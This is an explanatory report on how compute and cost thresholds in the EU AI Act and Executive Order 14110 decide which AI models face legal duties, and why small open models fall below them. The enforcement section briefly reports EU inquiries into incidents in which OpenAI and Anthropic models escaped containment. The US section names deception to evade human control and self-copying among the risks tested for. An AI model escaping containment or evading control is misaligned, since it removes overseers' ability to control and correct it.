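# Compute and cost thresholds in AI law and the small open models they exempt

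## What do compute and cost thresholds measure, and why do laws use them?

Compute and cost thresholds are numerical limits that determine which artificial intelligence (AI) models or developers have particular legal duties, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities, reporting to a government or publishing a safety plan. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI models (models able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks) to those trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order on entering office. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, added a cost threshold. California's SB 53 and later laws in New York and Illinois also use thresholds to determine whom they cover.

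Models below these thresholds are exempt from most of the duties. They include nearly all small open models, meaning models that anyone can download and that have up to a few tens of billions of parameters.

### The quantities involved

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed architecture. During training, the model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions of the next token. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), named after the format computers use for decimal numbers.

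FLOP counts the total number of operations, whereas FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-review article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, executes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at full speed for a week. At that rate, a single chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

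Parameters are also called weights. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, usually without the developer seeing how they use it. A free and open-source licence is a stricter condition because it also covers what users may do with the model. Neither publishing the weights nor choosing an open-source licence changes the compute count.

### Estimating training compute

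For dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains where the factor of six comes from. When the model makes a prediction (the forward pass), each parameter requires about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to change each parameter (the backward pass) takes about twice as many, for a total of about six.

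Sparse models, most commonly mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only these active parameters enter the formula. A hypothetical sparse model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, the same as a dense model with 40 billion parameters.

For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, according to its own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Six times 8 billion times 15 trillion is 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, reports the same figure. This is about 1/14 of the EU's 10^25 threshold and 1/139 of 10^26. To reach 10^25 with the same number of parameters, Meta would have needed about 208 trillion tokens. The largest corpus in *UberWeb*'s list of open models is the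 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used for its Qwen3 models, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used about one-sixth of the compute needed to reach the EU threshold.

The formula can also give the model size at which training crosses a threshold. A dense model trained on 36 trillion tokens crosses 10^25 floating-point operations at about 46 billion parameters, and one trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses it at about 111 billion. A small model therefore stays exempt unless its developer uses a lot of compute on steps that the formula leaves out.

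Small models use more compute than their size suggests. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimated the best split of a fixed compute budget between model size and training tokens, and one of its methods assigns about 220 billion tokens to a model with 10 billion parameters. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on nearly 70 times as many. It deliberately trained its smaller models well past the optimum because this makes them perform better for a given running cost. Such training has brought small models closer to the compute threshold, but they are still far below it.

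A large parameter count does not by itself put a model over the compute threshold. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the training compute of two large older models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, and both are below 10^25 floating-point operations.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Position against 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 32 times under |
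| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 14 times under |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 6 times under |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 0.8 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 4 times under |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 times under |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 times over |

GPT-3 has 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B but was trained with less than half the compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list eight unnamed models of roughly a billion parameters, and there too the one with the most parameters (3.8 billion) used the least compute. The Commission relies on these examples to set a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. It prefers compute to separate limits on parameters and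 data because compute combines the two into one number that developers can easily estimate, though it calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability.

Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed actually achieved. One of the Commission's examples took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP at 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, and they cite earlier work that found a largest gap of about two. This difference hardly matters for an 8-billion-parameter model, but a factor of two would decide which side of the EU threshold a model like Llama 3.1 70B falls on, so the Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30%.

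### What cost and revenue thresholds add

A cost threshold measures the money spent on a model. Much of that money goes on compute, so models that cost more usually also use more compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about $7 million, and for a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million. These figures exclude staff and earlier experiments, and they assume that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which Heim and Koessler call rather optimistic. At the same rate per FLOP, the compute for Llama 3.1 8B would cost about $500,000, or about $730,000 at the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes.

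A model can also be high on one measure and low on the other, sometimes because its developer planned it that way. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, point out that data written by people is expensive but takes no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot. A developer can shift between the two to stay under whichever threshold a law sets. They therefore recommend separate thresholds, with either one enough to trigger the law. Having both also helps when one is hard to measure. A developer that buys services from an outside AI provider may not know how much compute the provider used, but auditors can still check the invoice. If a law instead requires a model to cross both thresholds, a developer can avoid it by staying under either one.

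A fixed sum of money also buys more compute every year. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations per dollar doubles every 2.1 years for the chips used in machine learning. On that trend, the $70 million run would cost $35 million after about two years and $17.5 million after about four. It would then fall below a cost threshold of, say, $50 million, even though the model and its training compute were the same. Under a law that uses compute alone, cheaper hardware has the opposite effect, because more developers can afford to train models above the threshold.

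A developer's revenue gives a rough idea of whether it can afford lawyers, testers and security staff, which is sensible to check before imposing duties that require them. But revenue indicates little about any particular model. A company can cross a revenue threshold by selling more of an unrelated product, and a young company with rich investors and few sales can train a very capable model while staying below it. A revenue threshold used alone could cover an 8-billion-parameter model from a company as large as Meta, but it can only narrow a law's coverage if developers must also meet a compute threshold.

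### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, make the fullest case for compute thresholds, though for a limited purpose. They argue that a threshold should pick out models that deserve a closer look, and that capability tests and risk assessments should then determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. Other fields of regulation already work this way. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users, without first finding that a platform does harm.

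The main argument for compute thresholds is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. It rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises. Lower error tends to go with better performance on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or it fails while many people depend on it. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these relationships is imprecise and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

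In later work, Erben and colleagues, including Heim himself, conclude that the link between pre-training compute (the compute used in the first and largest phase of training) and capability has weakened. Compute still predicts average performance over many tasks to some extent, but predicts performance on any single task poorly. They cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 45% to 68% after further training that added about 2% to its compute. This is a serious limitation for safety law, because the capabilities that worry legislators, such as help with a cyberattack, are often specific skills.

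A stronger argument for compute thresholds is that developers can tell before training whether a model will cross them. A developer fixes the architecture and the amount of data and budgets for chips before a large run, so it can calculate the compute in advance. Erben and colleagues think developers would normally know some weeks before the main training run begins that a model will cross the threshold. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test. A compute threshold therefore allows a regulator to require protection against theft of the parameters during training.

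Outsiders can check compute, too. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes how a company that rents out computing power could estimate a customer's total use without inspecting the model. That total is an upper bound on the compute used in any single training run, and few customers have access to enough chips to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The check becomes less useful as the threshold is lowered. A training run the size of Llama 3.1 8B's would take a thousand H100 chips about 17 days at 50% utilisation, and far more customers can rent that much computing power than can rent enough for a run of 10^26 operations.

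Finally, compute costs money, so a high threshold spares universities, small companies and individual researchers without lawmakers having to define those groups. A compute threshold is also harder to evade than a limit on parameters, which a developer can reduce by pruning a finished model with little loss of ability. With a given training method, a developer who cuts compute gets a weaker model. Heim and Koessler want regulators to keep the thresholds under review, partly because knowledge of which models are risky will improve and partly because better training methods change how much ability a given amount of compute produces.

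*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds a clear lack of consensus on compute thresholds. Some researchers favour them if they are well executed, others oppose them as poor proxies for risk, and a third group would accept them only alongside more direct measures of risk. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers them a useful pre-screen at the training stage, but notes that they do not govern what happens to a model after training.

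With this kind of filter, wrongly selecting a harmless model is also easier to correct than missing a dangerous one. Later tests can show that a selected model is harmless, and the AI Act lets a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk (the Act's term for the risks of the most advanced models). A dangerous model below the threshold gets no such review unless the law provides another way to reach it. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its training compute.

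### Three things an exemption can mean

Whether exempting a particular model is a mistake depends on the reason for the exemption. Defenders of thresholds give at least three different reasons for exempting models, often in the same text.

One reason to exempt models below the threshold is safety, because they are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm. Heim and Koessler rely on this reason when they describe which models the threshold filters out, although they concede that some low-compute models could pose significant risks. If safety is the reason for the exemption, a single exempt model with a proven ability to cause large-scale harm counts heavily against the threshold. The threshold should then also fall as developers learn to get the same capability from less compute, unless society gets better at coping with that capability.

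Another reason to exempt a model is that regulating it may do more harm than good, even if it carries some risk. *Small models, big threats* (2026) offers evidence for this view. It found that existing limits on access to computing power leave enough for several kinds of harmful campaign with small models. It then measured ordinary business and academic uses of AI and concluded that limits tight enough to stop the attacks would significantly disrupt many of those uses. This result applies only partly to AI laws, because a duty to test a model or file a report is a lighter burden than losing access to chips. By this reasoning, the case for regulating small models depends not only on whether they are dangerous, but also on how many developers a lower threshold would cover, what the duties would cost them and how much harm those duties would prevent. For open-weight models, the harm prevented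 depends largely on what happens before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

The remaining reason to exempt a small model is that it is not at the frontier. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and the AI Act defines the relevant capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. An exemption on this ground does not depend on whether the model is dangerous. The law fails if a small model that rivals the best of its day stays below the threshold, but not if the model only equals the best of two years earlier. The threshold should also rise over time, because the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to five-fold a year.

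These reasons can support opposite changes to a threshold. Erben and colleagues consider the frontier and the regulator's limited capacity, and recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26, which would exempt even Llama 3.1 405B. Someone who took the threshold as a guarantee that models below it are safe, and believed that Llama 3.1 8B was dangerous, would have to lower it below 7.2 × 10^23. The same duties would then also apply to PaLM, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 70B. The AI Act allows both readings because it names its upper category after risk but defines it by reference to the frontier.

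## What does the EU AI Act require of models below its systemic-risk threshold?

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP to provide documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A free and open-source licence removes the documentation duties, so the developer of a small open model may be left with duties that mainly concern copyright. Below the threshold, the Act does not require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, report serious incidents or protect the parameters from theft.

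These duties fall on the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Releasing a model for free does not avoid them. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Under the Commission's later guidelines, the provider of a model in a public repository is the developer who uploaded it, not the company hosting the repository. A developer can avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU market, but a company that nevertheless builds the model into a product for that market becomes the provider.

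### Duties at each level of compute

The Act contains only one compute threshold, 10^25 FLOP. A lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, comes from guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. But a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech does not count, because it performs a narrow set of tasks, and a model below 10^23 FLOP does count if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

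The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). It raised the threshold after removing from its reference examples several models that academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research. The Commission decided these did not represent the models the Act should cover.

Even the higher number is low by current standards. A dense model with 8 billion parameters crosses 10^23 after about 2.1 trillion training tokens. Training Llama 3.1 8B took seven times that much compute, and training GPT-3 took three times as much. The 3.8-billion-parameter model among the Commission's examples falls below 10^23 because its developer used only 3.3 trillion tokens. If a model below 10^23 is not general-purpose, its developer has none of the duties described here.

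The provider of a model trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 floating-point operations has the basic duties listed on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. It must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, on matters such as the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a copyright policy that respects rights holders' opt-outs from data mining, and publish a summary of the training content using an AI Office template. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

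The technical documentation must include the results of the model's evaluation. This record-keeping duty is the closest the basic duties come to requiring safety testing, and Article 53 does not specify which tests a developer should run.

The provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations must evaluate it with standardised protocols and carry out adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model fail or cause harm. According to the European Commission, the provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on. These duties also apply to open-source models above the threshold, as do the documentation duties from which open-source models below it are exempt.

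The table applies the rules to two open-weight models. Alibaba released Qwen3-8B under Apache 2.0, a standard free and open-source licence. The entries for Llama 3.1 405B assume that Meta does not persuade the Commission to remove it from the systemic-risk category.

| Duty | Qwen3-8B (1.7 × 10^24 FLOP) | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | No, the licence removes it | Yes |
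| Information for companies building on the model | No, the licence removes it | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | No, the licence removes it | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation with the Commission on request | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission of the model | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation and adversarial testing | No | Yes |
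| Assessing and mitigating systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | No | Yes |

Both models came out before the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, so their developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The developer of a comparable model released today does not get this extra time.

### Which open models qualify for the exemption

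The open-source exemption covers only models whose licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute them. The developer must also publish the parameters, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations, and must not charge for any of this. A model doesn't qualify just because it can be downloaded, although many people call any such model open source.

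The European Commission's examples of licence terms that fail the test include a restriction to research or non-commercial use, a ban on redistribution, and a requirement to obtain a further licence once a product exceeds a certain number of monthly users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 has a clause of this last kind for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. On the Commission's reading, Llama 3.1 8B would not qualify, and Meta would have to produce the documentation that Alibaba can omit for Qwen3-8B. This difference comes from the licences rather than the models' capabilities, since both models have the same number of parameters and were trained with far less than 10^25 floating-point operations.

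The Commission allows developers to impose some restrictions without losing the exemption. A licence may prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided that the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular users. Developers may also verify who is downloading the model, but neither precaution is compulsory.

The Act exempts open models from the documentation requirements for two reasons. They contribute to research and economic growth, and publishing a model's parameters and architecture already provides much of the same transparency. Developers must still provide a copyright policy and training summary because published parameters reveal little about the training data. The transparency argument is less convincing as a reason to exempt evaluation results. Outsiders can test an open-weight model themselves, but the parameters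 do not show which tests the developer ran before release or what it found.

Other parts of the Act apply to AI systems, the products that companies build with models, regardless of training compute. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, adds a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose and systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The corrective measures expected of a provider depend partly on how it distributes the system, including through open-source release. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A product built on an 8-billion-parameter model can therefore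 violate the Act even though the model itself needs no safety assessment.

### Where 10^25 came from

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the member states negotiated such rules in 2023, after ChatGPT had become widely used. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves and proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct. The compromise reached in December set modest duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for a small top group. The Commission said at the time that a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations captured the most advanced models then available, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

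The 10^25 threshold reflected the training compute of frontier models in 2023. Nobody had derived it from a measured level of danger, and the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, contain no such derivation. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and 10^25 as an "initial threshold" that the Commission should adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks.

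Recital 111 gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust the threshold, but does not state whether it should go up or down. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it if the category is to contain only the most advanced models. The recital also calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, which is a demanding standard for a measure as rough as training compute.

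The code of practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show compliance. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the code's safety chapter was written on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. *AI Act Documents* also cites estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years, which is the main argument for a higher threshold.

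### What Article 51 presumes

Using more than 10^25 floating-point operations in training is evidence that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category, but it is not the legal test. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in the category if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. A separate paragraph presumes that any model above 10^25 has high-impact capabilities.

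The burden of proof is on the provider of a model above the threshold. *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins. In its notification, a provider can use benchmark results, forecasts, or details of the architecture and data to argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It cannot rely on safeguards that it has added or plans to add, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to control. The stricter duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, and end only if it agrees.

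The Act makes no presumption either way about models below the 10^25 compute threshold. If an 8-billion-parameter model matched the best models in the world, a literal reading of Article 51 would place it in the systemic-risk category at once. In practice, its developer would not have to tell anyone. The European Commission says that, until it adopts further rules on benchmarks, a provider has to notify the Commission only if its model crosses the compute threshold or if it makes a sufficiently large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A developer below the threshold has no duty to compare its model with the leading ones.

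A provider whose first estimate is below 10^25 must monitor its compute for as long as it keeps developing the model, because the Commission treats all later training by the same provider as part of the same model. This rule is unlikely to affect many small models. Alibaba would have to use almost five times the original training compute to develop Qwen3-8B further before the total reached 10^25, though this depends heavily on which operations count.

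The Commission also expects the bar for high-impact capabilities to rise as the leading models improve. A small model released in 2026 that matches the 2023 version of GPT-4 would therefore not qualify as a systemic-risk model on capability, even though the threshold was meant to capture GPT-4. This is the right result if small models are exempt because they are not at the frontier, but it is hard to defend if they are exempt because they are safe.

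### How the Commission can designate a smaller model

Designation is the Act's answer to a model that stays below 10^25 but belongs in the systemic-risk category anyway. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, part of which appears in Prighter's *Annex XIII*. There are seven:

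- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens
- the training compute, or a combination of substitutes such as estimated cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output that the model handles
- its results on benchmarks and evaluations, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the annex presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
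- the number of registered end users

The annex does not rank the criteria or set a minimum score. The European Commission has indicated that autonomy or tool use can be decisive, which suggests that a model need not do well on every criterion.

A small open model would give mixed results on these criteria. Qwen3-8B has few parameters and used little compute, but Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The benchmark criterion is most likely to identify a small model with unusual abilities. The two criteria on users fit open-weight models badly, because people who download a model and run it on their own computers do not register with its developer. A chatbot company knows how many business customers it has in the EU, but the developer of an open model may know only how often people downloaded the files from one repository. That figure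 can include the same user many times and omit every copy passed on elsewhere.

It is also unclear whether the Commission could designate a model that is widely used but not especially capable. Article 51 allows designation for equivalent capabilities "or an impact", and recital 111 also treats reach as an alternative to capabilities. However, the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so a provider could argue that popularity alone cannot create it. The Commission could reply that the words "or an impact" would then have no purpose. The question matters for small models because many are cheap to run and easy to build into products, so they could reach a large market without rivalling the most advanced models.

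The Commission has to learn about a model before it can designate it, and the exemptions reduce the information it receives. The developer of an open model below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission or prepare technical documentation for the AI Office, and a developer outside the EU does not need a representative there. The Commission can still request information, evaluate the model itself or receive an alert from the panel, and developers must cooperate with it whatever the model's licence. Evaluating open-weight models is relatively easy because anyone can obtain the parameters, but choosing which of a very large number of models to examine is harder.

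A designated provider takes on the stricter duties once the Commission informs it of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. With an open-weight model, the provider could still evaluate the model and report incidents, but protecting the parameters from theft achieves nothing once they are published. The Commission can order a recall from the market, but this would not remove copies people have already downloaded.

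### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Most people who work with open models fine-tune them, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data, often for a particular task. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider. Under a European Commission rule, they normally become one only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

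For Llama 3.1 8B, one-third of the original training compute is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Reaching that would require training all 8 billion parameters on about 5 trillion more tokens, which would cost roughly $240,000 under the earlier assumptions about chip rental and utilisation. A fine-tuning run on 1 billion tokens would use one five-thousandth of that compute. Nearly all fine-tuners of small open models will therefore have no duties as providers, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion.

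If the modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10^23 FLOP for a model outside the systemic-risk category and a third of 10^25 FLOP for one inside it. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the lower threshold corresponds to training on about 0.7 trillion tokens, so a modifier of a poorly documented model could become a provider after much less training. Developers of open models usually publish the number of parameters and often the number of training tokens, which together are enough to estimate the original compute.

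The Commission made the threshold relative to avoid discouraging work on small models. A given amount of new data takes less compute to process on a small model than on a large one, and a relative threshold falls in proportion. This reasoning holds for the compute a modification needs, but it does not show that modifications below the one-third threshold have little effect. Erben and colleagues cite a small model that improved greatly in mathematics with only about one-seventeenth of the compute that would make a modifier a provider.

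In principle, compute is again only an indication of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the guidelines' underlying test. The Commission could therefore treat a drastic modification that used little compute as an exception. But it has given fine-tuners little reason to expect this, since in its public explanation it refers specifically to the one-third figure and promises that most fine-tuning will remain free of duties.

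These rules leave nobody responsible for some models. Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes an open 8-billion-parameter model to write malicious software and publishes the result. The hobbyist has used far too little compute to become a provider, and the original developer's duties cover only further work that it does itself or commissions. Criminal law or the Act's rules on AI systems might still apply, but neither the hobbyist nor the developer would have to document or evaluate the new model.

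A modifier who uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute has limited duties if that model is outside the systemic-risk category. The documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification and its data, and the open-source exemption is available on the usual conditions. Llama 3.1 405B is inside the category, so a developer who used more than 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it would be presumed to have made a new model with high-impact capabilities, and would have to notify the Commission and take on all the stricter duties.

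### Enforcement at the end of 2026

The threshold has not changed since the Act came into force. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in sensitive decisions about people, to December 2027 and August 2028, but Article 51 still sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Whether the Commission should change it is disputed.

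The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the limit is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine a company simply for refusing a request for information, according to the journalist Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. These powers also cover the basic duties, so a developer that publishes no training summary for a small open model can be fined, although nothing obliges it to find out whether the model is dangerous.

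The Commission began in late August by sending requests about safety and security measures to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, and in October it was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests do not imply that any company broke the rules. The Commission contacted at least twice as many companies as the drafters of the code of practice expected to have systemic-risk duties, so some recipients may have only smaller models. This is a guess, because the Commission has not named the companies.

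The EU has limited capacity to enforce the AI Act's rules on models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff shortly before the enforcement powers took effect. The scientific panel is also new, since the Commission appointed its members only in June 2026. The most advanced models are therefore likely to take priority, and the panel's recent work fits that expectation. According to the European Commission's notice of 25 November 2026, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel contributed to requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped containment.

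The Commission has no confirmed designations of models below 10^25. It has had the power to designate them since 2 August 2025, a year before it could impose fines. The November notice mentions the first enforcement actions under the Act but no designation, and claims on other websites that the Commission designated models in May 2026 remain unconfirmed. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, so any designation should appear there.

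On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act, as Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* explains. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function, far above the Digital Services Act's user threshold. The Commission had to decide whether a chatbot could count as a search engine, but it did not have to show that ChatGPT was dangerous or unusually capable. To designate a small model under the AI Act, the Commission would have to justify the decision using the Annex XIII criteria, because no single number would be enough.

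## What did Executive Order 14110 leave unreported?

Executive Order 14110 left nearly every AI model unreported, including all small open models built for general use. The order, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and as of the end of 2026 no federal rule requires developers to report or test a model because of its training compute.

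### What companies had to report

The duty fell on companies that were developing, or showed an intention to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines this as a model that meets five conditions:

- its developer trained it on broad data
- it generally learns from the data itself, without human labels
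- it contains at least tens of billions of parameters
- it is applicable across a wide range of contexts
- it performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so

The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities; and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer adds safeguards. This matters for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

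A model with 8 billion parameters falls outside the definition because of its size alone, however dangerous it is. But among general-purpose models, the size condition exempts almost none that the compute threshold doesn't already exempt. A dense model with 20 billion parameters would have to train on about 830 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, 23 times the corpus Alibaba used for Qwen3.

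Companies had to report three things to the government. The first was their current and planned training, including how they protected it against attack. The second was who owned and held the model's parameters and how they kept them secure. The third was the results of adversarial tests, known as red-teaming, and what they had done in response. Until the government's standards institute, NIST, issued guidance on such tests, companies had to include any results they already had on biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

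The provision required companies to report information, but it did not order them to run any particular test or delay a release. A company could still publish the parameters of a reportable model. The government's power to demand the information came from the Defense Production Act, which lets it collect information about industries important to national defence.

The order separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and total computing power, if the machines were in one data centre and connected at more than 100 gigabits per second. Such a cluster would need about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, at the chip speed the European Commission uses in its example. A developer could cross the model threshold of 10^26 operations without one, since 25,000 of these chips would reach it in about three months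 at 50% utilisation. Small models need far less computing, and a cluster at the reporting threshold could in theory repeat the training of Llama 3.1 8B in two hours.

### A threshold above every known model

No publicly known model had been trained with 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, a fifth of the threshold. Nearly a year later, in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department wrote that the threshold still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the model or cluster thresholds. The model threshold was 2.6 times the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it had released that July.

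The order was aimed at the next generation of models, which explains why it covered planned training as well as finished models. Its threshold left out GPT-4, which the EU's threshold includes. The exemption is easier to defend as a way to monitor the most advanced models with few reports than as a finding that existing models were safe, since nobody had to show that they were. The 10^26 figure was meant to be provisional, since the order told the Commerce Department to define its own technical conditions and update them regularly. State legislators later adopted the same figure.

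### Why biological models had a lower threshold

The order treated biological models as potentially dangerous at a far lower compute threshold than all other models. The provision that sets this threshold gives no reason for it, but there are good arguments for treating these models separately.

A model trained only on DNA or protein sequences gains much more biological ability from the same number of operations than a general-purpose language model, because most of the language model's training is unrelated to biology. The two kinds of model also pose different dangers. Jonas Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) argues that language models could help more people carry out attacks that experts already know how to carry out, while biological design tools could help skilled people make something worse than existing pathogens. A model can pose the second danger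 without being good at conversation, programming or anything else that requires frontier compute.

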